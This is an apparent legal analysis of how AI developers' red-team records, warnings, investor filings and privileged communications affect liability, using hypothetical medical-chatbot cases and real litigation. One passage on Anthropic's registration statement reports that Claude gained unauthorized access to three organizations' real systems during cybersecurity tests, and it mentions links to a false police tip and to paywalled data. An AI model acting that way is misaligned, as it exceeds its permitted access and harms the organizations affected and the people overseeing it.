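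Other scholars questioned how to interpret such experiments. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that the result should surprise nobody after the Pinto controversy. He repeated the popular account that Ford rejected an $11 change to each Pinto because of a cost-benefit analysis. If a specialist remembered the case that way, many participants may have too, and the experiment may partly have measured the Pinto's reputation. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, rejected Viscusi and Reid Hastie's case for reform, which was based on a related experiment about hindsight.

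For AI developers, the larger problem is that Viscusi didn't compare a company that had recorded a flaw, as in a red-team log, with one that had never looked for it. The experiment compared ways of deciding about a risk, and even the company that did no analysis had thought there might be some risk. It is therefore much better evidence about memos that weigh the cost of a repair against human lives than about test results.

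Judges can also reduce what juries award. In a companion study, *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (2000), Viscusi found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than mock jurors. In another fuel-tank case, a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors in 1999, but the amount later fell to about $1 billion, according to *Polishing up the Pinto*. A developer deciding what to write down may still worry about the jury's original award, since it makes the headlines and influences settlements.

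### Two developers with the same flaw

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each sell a medical chatbot. Testers at each company find that its chatbot recommends an adult dose for a child in 40 of 1,000 realistic conversations, and both companies record the result. Six months after release, each chatbot gives a parent a wrong dose, and the parent's child is injured.

Alder's file also shows that its engineers added a filter and retested the chatbot, which then failed in 2 of 1,000 conversations. They tried a stricter filter that caught those two errors but also blocked correct emergency advice in 150 conversations. Alder told parents to confirm any dose with a pharmacist. A vice president approved the release, recorded these reasons and ordered another test in 30 days.

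Birch's file ends with the 40 failures. The injured child's lawyer can show that Birch knew of a probable danger and can argue that nobody acted on it. Even if Birch installed the same filter as Alder, its engineers would have to reconstruct from memory, under hostile questioning, what they did and why. The software's version history might confirm the change, but it probably wouldn't show why Birch decided to release. Birch's one advantage is that its file doesn't show that any executive saw the test, so the claimant would have to prove that another way, perhaps through a former employee like Copp.

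Alder's file is better proof of knowledge than Birch's, because a vice president appears in it. But it also shows that the company cut the failure rate by 95% and had a safety reason for going no further. A claimant would struggle to prove conscious disregard on that evidence. Recklessness would also be hard to prove, because a filter that blocks emergency advice is more than a slight burden. The record of Alder's response mainly protects it from punitive damages, and the company could still lose an ordinary negligence claim if the jury thought it should have delayed the release.

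That protection depends on what the reasons are. If the vice president had written that a better filter would cost $2 million and injured users would probably win only $500,000, Alder would have had a document like exhibit 125. In Viscusi's sequel, the company that fared best explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements and that it had chosen changes that might save more lives at less cost. Alder's comparison of dosing errors with blocked emergency advice is closer to that explanation.

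A document's wording also matters. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Stubblefield*, another case about a fatal car fire, a Ford document called a $2 million cost difference "marginal". As Viscusi points out, economists use the word to mean "additional", but it can sound as if Ford thought the cost trivial and still refused to pay it. The court cited the document to support an $8 million punitive award. An AI developer that describes a remaining risk as "acceptable" should explain what it compared the risk with.

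Alder must also do what it committed to in its file. If it never ran the 30-day test, the claimant could use the vice president's order to show that the company knew further checks were needed and neglected them.

### Whether ignorance avoids punishment

Not testing gives a developer limited protection from a finding of recklessness, because the Restatement covers obvious risks as well as known ones. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the developer recognized the danger if the developer knew facts that would have made it obvious to others in its position. The developer of an email assistant knows that the assistant reads messages from strangers and can forward files, and it has probably read about attacks on similar products. A jury could find the risk of prompt injection obvious from those facts, even without test results.

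This still requires more than constructive knowledge. The developer must actually know the facts that reveal the risk, although some courts also accept proof that it had reason to know them. Suppose the medical chatbot gives a dangerous dose only for a rare combination of drugs. A developer that never tested the combination may not know any facts that would reveal the flaw.

The claimant could argue instead that releasing a medical chatbot without testing it was reckless in itself. The outcome would then depend largely on the cost of the test. A $100,000 test that addresses $500,000 of expected harm costs a fifth as much as that harm, which may be too much to count as slight. The argument is much stronger if a $1,000 test would have revealed the flaw.

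Ignorance is a stronger defense under California's requirement of conscious disregard, because the claimant must prove that the company's leaders were aware of a probable danger. The claimant can still prove this without a document. The court in *Grimshaw* noted that direct evidence of a state of mind is rare and allowed the jury to consider circumstances, including Copp's forced retirement, which he blamed on his outspokenness about safety and Ford blamed on absences and poor work. Against an AI developer, a claimant might use user complaints, published research on similar models or an executive's decision to cancel a planned test. The cancellation could be especially damaging if the executive had no good reason for it.

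Such evidence may still fall short of clear and convincing proof, so a developer that doesn't look keeps some advantage over one that finds a flaw and ignores it. The advantage is small for a well-known problem such as prompt injection. With the rare drug combination, a developer that didn't know about the flaw may avoid punitive damages, but would still owe compensation if a reasonable developer would have run the test.

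## When disclosure protects a developer and when silence or reassurance does not

A developer that tells users about a flaw gives claimants evidence that it knew of the flaw. The disclosure may also defeat their claims, because several legal rules depend on what the injured person knew about the danger. Under the rules against deceiving customers and investors, reassuring people usually creates more legal risk for a developer than warning them.

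### How a warning can defeat a claim

To win a failure-to-warn claim, the injured person generally has to show that the maker knew or should have known of the danger, that ordinary users would not have recognized it, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. If the maker clearly told users about a red-team finding, it met its duty to warn, and the claim no longer depends on what it knew.

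Suppose the medical chatbot's developer puts a notice above every answer about children's medicine, warning parents that the dose may be too high and that they should call a pharmacist first. A parent who saw and ignored the notice would have a weak failure-to-warn claim, even though the notice proves that the developer knew of the flaw.

Manufacturers owe professionals less explanation of a product's dangers. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim by an air-conditioning technician who said he had inhaled a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant is heated, because trained technicians knew or should have known of that hazard. A drug company can similarly meet its duty to patients by warning their doctors. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the same court held that a supplier that leaves a buyer to pass on a warning must show that it actually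 and reasonably relied on the buyer to do so. A system card therefore protects a developer more when the customer is a hospital whose pharmacists check each answer than when it is a start-up that builds a parenting app and employs nobody with medical training.

A warning that fails as a complete defense can still lower what the developer owes, because most states reduce an award by the claimant's share of the fault. If a parent's losses are $1 million and the jury finds the parent 30% at fault for ignoring the warning, the developer owes $700,000. In many states the parent would recover nothing if their share of the fault reached 50% or 51%, but California has no such cutoff.

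Claims for fraud or negligent misrepresentation require the claimant to have reasonably relied on a false statement. A specific warning makes reliance harder to justify, but correct information elsewhere may not. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct rule. A British Columbia tribunal ruled for the customer, seeing no reason why he should have known that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

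### Walters v. OpenAI

OpenAI's public warnings about false output helped it win a defamation lawsuit over a ChatGPT response. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the suit as apparently the first over defamation by a chatbot. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint. The summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Walters sued in Georgia. The court at first let the case proceed without explaining why, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. On May 19, 2025, after discovery, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI.

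Words are defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take them as fact, and Judge Cason applied this test to a reader in Riehl's position. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), attributes the result to ChatGPT's notices that it sometimes generates inaccurate information and to Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent answers before, and he caught the error and did not publish it. The judge also counted the warnings as evidence that OpenAI had not been negligent.

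As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) reports that he could not have met that standard even if a reader had taken the summary as fact. OpenAI knew, and had announced, that ChatGPT sometimes invents facts, but nobody there knew that it would invent this one about Walters. Knowing about a documented failure mode therefore did not amount to actual malice in this kind of case.

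Walters's lawyers had compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who admits up front that a story may not be true. They argued that "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" should not be enough to avoid liability, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). The comparison has some force, since a newspaper that prints a damaging rumor can be liable even if it says it has doubts. OpenAI's position would have been weaker if Riehl had believed the summary and passed it on. The decision also comes from a single trial judge, and no other court has to follow it.

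The case is a poor guide to claims about physical injuries. A warning about accuracy can prevent defamation altogether by changing how a reader understands an accusation, but a wrong dose is just as harmful to someone who takes it despite the warning.

### What a warning cannot do

Courts consider whether a warning described the danger specifically and whether it was likely to reach the person at risk. A paragraph about dosing errors deep in a system card will reach engineers and a few journalists, but few parents. A notice under every answer that the chatbot "can make mistakes" will reach parents, but it doesn't tell them that the mistakes include recommending adult doses for children. In many courts, a parent who never read a warning cannot base a claim on its wording, because they wouldn't have read a better-worded one either, but they can still argue that the developer put it where nobody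 would look.

Bystanders never get to read a warning. If a home agent turns on the stove at night and the fire spreads next door, the developer cannot argue that the neighbor accepted the product's terms or ignored its notices. The developer might blame the resident who bought the agent, which in some states would reduce what the developer pays.

Disclosure is less likely to protect a developer that knows children use its product. A ten-year-old may not understand a warning written for adults, and courts expect a child to be only as careful as other children of that age. Many states treat the youngest children as incapable of fault. Minors can also cancel most contracts, so a disclaimer in the terms of service is unreliable. A notice to parents may help if they can supervise their children.

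The most important limit is that, according to the Restatement of product liability law, a warning does not substitute for a reasonably safe design. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic put a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch wheel, despite a prominent label forbidding it, and the tire exploded. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because the company could have used a safer design that its competitors had already adopted. The mechanic's failure to follow the label was only one factor for the jury to weigh. A chatbot developer that could have installed a $20,000 filter would face the same argument, even if its notice about doses were clear.

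European law is similar. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. According to its preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive also bars companies from excluding their liability by contract.

### Statements that a developer's own tests contradict

Suppose the chatbot's developer advertises that dosing errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, but its red-team log records 40 in 1,000, which is 400 times the advertised rate. A parent who chose the chatbot because of the advertisement could sue for fraud, and the log would be the best evidence that the company knew its claim was false. In California, the parent could also recover punitive damages for intentional misrepresentation by proving that the company meant to deprive customers of their property or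 rights or otherwise injure them.

Consumer-protection law is easier to use because it often does not require proof of intent. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the main federal statute, treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decisions. Only the government can sue under that statute, but states have their own versions, many of which also let customers sue. Some state attorneys general have already used these laws against AI companies. These claims do not require a physical injury. In California, a private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, but a subscription fee could be enough.

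Specific claims carry the most risk. Courts usually treat a phrase like "our safest model yet" as sales talk that nobody relies on, but lawyers can check a stated error rate. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold software for summarizing hospital records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to tell customers about known harmful uses.

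A true statement can mislead too. If the chatbot's developer reports a low error rate but leaves out that it tested only questions about adults, parents will wrongly assume the rate applies to questions about children. Lawyers call this a half-truth. Complete silence is harder to challenge as deception, although some states require sellers to reveal a serious safety hazard that buyers could not discover themselves.

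Reassurance can even make a developer liable despite an adequately worded warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), an antibiotic's label warned of a rare and fatal blood disorder, but the California Supreme Court held that a jury could still find the manufacturer liable because it had promoted the drug so heavily that doctors discounted the warning. A developer runs the same risk if its system card describes dosing errors while its marketing shows a relieved parent following the chatbot's advice.

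SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that reported its tests honestly and turned out to be wrong has a defense.

### Risks that have already happened

A developer that sells shares to the public also owes accurate information to investors. Rule 10b-5, the general antifraud rule, covers false statements and half-truths about important facts if the company acted knowingly or recklessly. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule on misleading statements. Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter about the registration statement that a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Investors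 can recover for an important misstatement, or for leaving out a fact the rules require, without proving that the company intended to deceive anyone.

A registration statement must include "risk factors", which describe what could go wrong. They are meant to protect the company, but they can mislead investors if they describe a problem as only possible after it has happened. In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside software developers. Executives received an internal memo describing the flaw and warning that disclosure would attract regulators. In its next two quarterly filings, the company told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, let investors sue over those filings, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, later settled for $350 million.

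The same court went further in a 2023 case against Facebook, which had warned that outsiders could misuse user data when it allegedly knew that Cambridge Analytica already had. The court allowed the claim even though the misuse had not yet visibly damaged Facebook's business. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the appeal in 2024 without ruling. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had reasoned in 2015 that investors read risk factors as statements about the future and do not infer from them that nothing is wrong now.

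### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit. It publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. According to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors, more than four times as many as Meta's.

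Many of the warnings use the word "could". Ortutay quotes a warning that increasingly autonomous AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Another begins "Even if our own models do not cause such harm" and warns that an incident at any company could damage the whole industry.

By October, some unauthorized actions had already happened. In July, Anthropic announced that Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic says it is investigating three real-world incidents*. News outlets later linked Anthropic's models to a false tip sent to the Philadelphia police and, the day before the filing, to vote data taken from behind a paywall in Georgia. A shareholder's lawyer could cite the Facebook decision and argue that the word "could" in the filing presented such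 actions as hypothetical.

That claim would face serious obstacles. Unlike Google, which had kept its flaw secret, Anthropic had announced the July incidents itself, so it would be difficult to argue that it hid them from the market. Courts also read a risk factor together with the rest of the document, and a warning about future incidents is accurate if the filing also tells investors about the past ones. The lawyer would also have to show that the risk described had already occurred. Breaking into three organizations' systems is a harmful action without human approval, but Anthropic could reply that "at scale" means something much larger.

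The October document was a preliminary version, marked on its cover as incomplete and subject to change. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stands when it takes effect, so a company can correct a draft before then. Anthropic had filed a second amendment by November 10. Its strongest protection would be to update the risk factors whenever its own records show that a listed risk has occurred. Any developer would be in the most danger if it recorded a serious incident internally, did not disclose it publicly, and continued to describe such incidents in its filing as possible.

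The filing also contains reassurance, such as the cover page's reference to Anthropic's commitment to AI "safety and responsibility". Courts generally treat such language as an aspiration, and investors would need evidence of something more specific to challenge it. A risk rating is easier to test. In August, Anthropic's risk report cited the cybersecurity incidents in raising its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the danger that a model would tamper with the systems of an organization using it, SiliconANGLE reported. The company added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

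Such a rating is an opinion, and an opinion can be wrong without being misleading. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court explained that a company can be liable for an opinion it does not hold, or for leaving out facts about the opinion's basis that investors would expect to know. The Court's example was a company that declares its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a developer that has never tested its chatbot on questions about children may mislead investors by telling them it believes the chatbot is safe for children, so not testing does not protect it. Anthropic gave readers the basis for its opinion by publishing the incidents, the new rating and its doubts about that rating.

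A long filing is not necessarily a candid one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". He complains that it mentions the risk to human survival only briefly and treats problems of alignment (getting models to act as intended) as ordinary business matters. Mills called the same risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. To sue, an investor would have to identify an important fact that the filing misstated or left out, not just object to its emphasis.

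What a company tells investors can be used against it in other lawsuits. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Anthropic's amended filing from that week, in which the company warned that a catastrophic incident might exceed what the insurance industry could cover. The groups use the passage to argue that the companies know how dangerous their work is. The passage proves nothing about a particular flaw, but Anthropic could not safely have left the risk out of its filing if it considered it important to investors.

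### Four ways to handle a known flaw

The table compares what the medical chatbot's developer could do about the dosing errors if a cheap filter would prevent most of them.

| Developer's choice | Claims by injured users | Punitive damages | Claims of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the filter and accurately discloses the remaining errors | Weak if the notice reaches parents and no better fix was reasonable | Unlikely | Unlikely |
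| Discloses the errors but leaves out the filter | Weaker on failure to warn, strong on design | Possible, since the notice proves knowledge | Unlikely if the notice is accurate |
| Stays silent and leaves out the filter | Strong on both once the claimant obtains the log | Possible, and the silence looks like indifference | Possible if other statements become half-truths |
| Advertises the doses as safe for children | Strong, and the parent's trust looks reasonable | Most likely | Strong, even without an injury |

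False reassurance is the worst choice in every column. Its only advantage is that it helps sales, and that advantage ends when someone compares the developer's advertising with its failure log.

The comparison between silence and disclosure without a fix is closer. Suppose the flaw would cause one $5 million injury a year. If the developer stays silent, perhaps only 30% of injured families connect the injury to the chatbot and sue, but 90% of those win, so the developer's expected cost is $1.35 million a year. If it publishes a prominent notice, perhaps 60% sue and 40% of those win, so the expected cost is $1.2 million. The notice also prevents some injuries. If it leads a third of the parents who would have given a wrong dose to call a pharmacist instead, the expected cost falls to $800,000.

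Suppose the developer puts the same information only in its system card. Lawyers find it, so 60% of families still sue. Parents don't see it, so it prevents no injuries, and 80% of the families who sue win because they were never warned. The expected cost is $2.4 million, well above the cost of silence. These percentages are invented, and different ones could reverse the ranking, but they show why a company's lawyers might object to a candid system card and approve a blunt notice on the screen. A developer that publishes a flaw for researchers reduces its liability by also warning the people it could hurt.

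## How internal records reach a court, and what privilege protects

A developer may have to hand over an unpublished red-team finding in discovery, so publishing the finding mainly affects how early an injured person's lawyer learns of it. Sending tests through the company's lawyers can keep the lawyers' advice confidential, but rarely the test results.

### From the test log to the lawsuit

Suppose a tester finds that the medical chatbot made 40 dosing errors in 1,000 conversations. The result goes into a log, the tester complains about it in a chat channel, and an engineer puts it on a slide for the release meeting. The published system card mentions only "occasional dosing errors". When a wrong dose injures a child, the family's lawyer starts with the card because it is the only one of these records that outsiders can read.

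Federal courts dismiss a complaint unless its facts make the claim plausible, and a claimant usually has to write it without seeing the company's files. The card lets the family quote the developer's own account of the flaw. The quotation adds little to a negligence claim, since the family already has the conversation containing the wrong dose and doesn't have to allege that the developer knew of the flaw. It adds more to a claim for fraud or punitive damages. It could matter most to investors suing for securities fraud, who must plead facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness and normally get no discovery until the complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

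If the court doesn't dismiss the complaint, the family can obtain the log, the chat messages and the slide in discovery. Requests must be proportionate to the case, so the developer might object that handing over millions of users' conversations is too burdensome. That objection is weak against a request for one test report. A judge can order the family's lawyer to keep trade secrets confidential, though the lawyer can still use them in the case.

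Discovery requests can also cover records about earlier products. A discussion draft by the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) describes a dispute over how far back TikTok's owner had to search. The claimants argued that TikTok used components from older apps, and that the differences between those apps and TikTok were relevant to what the company knew and whether a safer design was feasible. The court allowed discovery back to January 2016, about a year before TikTok's launch. AI developers can likewise expect requests for red-team reports on the models that preceded the one in the lawsuit.

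Some invented figures illustrate how much exposure publication itself adds. Suppose a claim that depends on knowledge survives a motion to dismiss 80% of the time if the family can quote the system card and 60% of the time if it can't. After discovery the family has the log either way, and an even chance of winning $5 million. The developer's expected cost is $2 million with the card and $1.5 million without it, so three-quarters of the exposure would exist if the developer had published nothing. The share due to publication would be larger if families who would never have sued learned of the problem from the card, and smaller if a former employee leaked the log.

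### What the jury may see

A document that the family's lawyer obtains in discovery still has to satisfy the rules of evidence. Most states model theirs on the federal rules.

Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statements don't count as hearsay when its opponent offers them. For a company, this covers what employees say or write about matters within their jobs while they work there. A tester doesn't need authority to speak for the developer, so both a test log and an angry chat message can qualify.

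If the developer endorsed an outside red-teamer's report, the law treats the report as the developer's own statement, even if the red-teamer was neither an employee nor an agent. The family can also offer the report only to show that someone had warned the developer, and for that purpose the report need not be correct.

A developer can't use the same rule to introduce its own favorable documents. It needs an exception, usually the one for records a business makes routinely at the time of the events. Alder, the developer that added a filter and retested its chatbot, could probably introduce the retest log under that exception. It would have more trouble introducing a memo it wrote after the injury to justify the release, because courts distrust records a company prepares with a lawsuit in mind.

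Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence isn't unfairly prejudicial just because it is damaging, and evidence of the 40 dosing errors would almost certainly be admitted. A report on whether the same model could help someone build a biological weapon has little to do with a child's dose and might frighten jurors, so the developer would have a good argument for excluding it. It could make the same argument about a chief executive's remarks on human extinction.

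Under Rule 407, if the developer installs a filter after the child's injury, the family can't use the filter to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging companies from making products safer. A judge may still admit the repair for another purpose, such as proving that a filter was feasible if the developer denies it. The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in question, so a second child injured after the filter was installed could use it as evidence. Since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California courts have not applied the state's version of the rule to strict product-liability claims.

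The repair rule often doesn't cover the investigation that led to the repair. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of a stress test that the manufacturer ran after a crash, because a test is not a repair. If an AI developer patches its chatbot and writes a frank report on what went wrong, the jury may see the report but not the patch. This is awkward for a rule meant to encourage safety, because engineers usually need the report to make the patch.

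### What lawyers can keep confidential

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended it to employees below senior management who give information to the company's lawyers. The Court also held that the privilege protects the communication, not the underlying facts. The developer can therefore withhold a tester's email asking the developer's lawyer whether the dosing errors require a warning, but attaching the log to that email doesn't make the log privileged, and the privilege doesn't stop the tester from testifying about the 40 failures.

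A related rule protects "work product", meaning documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent can sometimes obtain these documents if it has a substantial need for the facts in them and no other reasonable way to get those facts. Lawyers' opinions and strategies receive much stronger protection. The results of a test that a developer runs before every release are not work product, because the developer would run the test even if it expected no lawsuit.

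Having a law firm hire the red team may not keep its report privileged. After a 2019 data breach, Capital One's outside lawyers engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for such work and would have needed a similar report anyway. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. Target, by contrast, ran two investigations of its own breach, an ordinary one and a separate one to help its lawyers, and in 2015 a court protected most of the second.

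Courts don't agree on how important the legal purpose must be. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in 2014 that legal advice need only be one of the significant purposes of an internal investigation, even if regulations also require the company to investigate. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, asks whether legal advice was the primary purpose. Under either test, a lawyer's inquiry into whether employees broke the law is easier to protect than a count of wrong doses. Keeping the count secret would also make the chatbot harder to fix, because the engineers need it.

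Some companies have asked for a privilege for candid self-criticism, whether or not a lawyer took part. A federal trial court recognized one in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), reasoning that doctors wouldn't review each other's work honestly if patients could use the minutes in lawsuits. Federal courts have mostly declined to extend it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a ship operator's routine safety reviews, partly because companies already have good reasons to conduct them, including avoiding lawsuits. A few statutes keep certain safety reports out of court, but an AI developer can't count on the self-criticism privilege to protect an ordinary red-team log.

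### Relying on advice and deleting records

A company can also lose privilege by relying on its lawyers' advice in its defense. A dispute over privilege arose in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, which had built two training datasets from pirated books and deleted the datasets in mid-2022. An employee had downloaded the books from the website Library Genesis in 2018. OpenAI's lawyers first told the authors suing the company that it had deleted the datasets because it no longer used them. OpenAI later withdrew that explanation and argued that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 a magistrate judge held that OpenAI had waived the privilege.

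District Judge Sidney Stein (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, reversed that ruling. He found that the statement about non-use had revealed no legal advice, and that OpenAI had only denied infringing willfully, without claiming that it believed its conduct was lawful. If OpenAI offered testimony that it believed this, it would lose the privilege. Stein also said OpenAI's lawyers had improperly told a witness not to answer a question about non-privileged facts. Similarly, a developer accused of ignoring dosing errors can either keep its lawyers' advice secret or tell the jury that they approved the release and expect to disclose what they said.

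Deleting the log is riskier for a company than producing it. A company may routinely delete old records on a schedule unless a statute requires it to keep them, but it must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. If it then loses electronic records through carelessness, and nobody can replace them, a federal judge may order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavorable, or enter judgment against the company.

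During its court case with the game maker Epic, Google let employees' chats disappear after 24 hours, and in 2023 the judge told jurors they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Deletion also often fails. OpenAI eventually recovered versions of its two datasets and gave them to the authors, who say they are incomplete.

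### District of Columbia v. Meta

Lawyers who want fewer damaging documents more often suggest changing a report than deleting it. In a dispute over Meta's research on teenage users of its social networks, courts have disagreed about whether privilege protects such advice.

The District of Columbia sued Meta under the District's consumer-protection law in October 2023, and Meta began handing over documents the following January. In 2025 the District's lawyers noticed that four of the documents seemed to contain legal advice and alerted Meta. Meta took them back under court rules that let a party reclaim privileged documents produced by mistake. The District then asked the court to rule that the four documents were not privileged.

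The documents record exchanges among Meta's researchers between November 2022 and July 2023, when federal lawsuits over the same alleged harms were already under way. Judge Yvonne Williams read them privately before ruling in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two of them, she wrote, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove material showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on mental health. The last concerned edits to a presentation for executives about harmful content that teenagers saw.

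The District argued that Meta had given up its privilege by publicly denying that it buried unwelcome research. Williams disagreed, because the executive who made the denial in a 2021 interview had disclosed no legal advice. But on October 23, 2025, she ordered Meta to produce the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. In her view, the exception also covers other serious misconduct that undermines the court process. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had.

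Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and denied that anyone had deleted or destroyed research findings (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025). In January 2026 the judge refused to reconsider and accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in describing the documents (Curley, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, 2026).

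A week later, Peter Kang, the magistrate judge supervising discovery in the federal lawsuits in California, reached the opposite result on the same four documents. He had before him sworn statements from Meta's employees, which the D.C. judge had declined to consider. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, quotes his reasoning at length. Kang agreed that privilege would not protect advice to destroy evidence or alter it irreversibly. But Meta had kept the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice, so he found that no evidence had disappeared. The lawyers' messages stayed privileged, but Meta had to produce the earlier versions so that the claimants could see what had changed. Kang added that he might reach a different conclusion if those versions turned out not to exist.

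A state judge in Los Angeles also sided with Meta that week. Her ruling protects lawyers' advice about the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to step in, with support from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice. Their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) objected that almost any advice about legal risk makes a claim harder to prove, so a test based on obscuring liability could remove privilege from ordinary legal work. Company lawyers routinely warn employees not to present a guess as a finding or write "this is negligence" in their notes. The two business groups predicted that some companies would stop asking for advice and would censor their own documents.

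The objection that the test is too broad is a good one, because telling a tester to change "the chatbot will kill children" to "the chatbot gave 40 unsafe doses" improves the record. The prediction about self-censorship is less convincing. The brief gives no example of it, and strong privilege doesn't guarantee candor. According to the D.C. judge's reading of the four documents, lawyers urged researchers to remove findings even though the lawyers presumably expected their advice to stay secret.

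On July 16, 2026, the appeals court refused to intervene. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court's standard, under which Meta would win only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that it had used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud. The court could therefore let the order stand without endorsing the trial judge's broad view of misconduct.

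In the California litigation, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has since drawn a more practical distinction, between legal and business advice. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, was due to testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that in August the judge declined to bar his testimony outright. In her view, a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which isn't privileged. She did protect one document that consisted entirely of legal opinion, and she doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to the case. She also explained that a witness may describe what the report contained before the change, even if the lawyer's instruction is privileged.

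A company can't make a document privileged just by labeling it so. In September a judge ordered Meta to recheck its privilege claims on 300 documents, after the claimants' lawyers complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". Their evidence included Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

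If the medical chatbot's developer dropped the 40 dosing errors from a red-team report at a lawyer's suggestion, the family could probably obtain both versions under any of these rulings. The jury might then learn about the errors and wonder why the developer removed them. If the lawyer instead persuades the developer never to run the test, there are no drafts to compare, and the Los Angeles ruling protects that kind of advice.

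### The European rules on withheld evidence

Most EU countries have no equivalent of American discovery. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives injured people a narrower right to a company's records. No court has yet used it in a case about an AI system, because it covers only new products.

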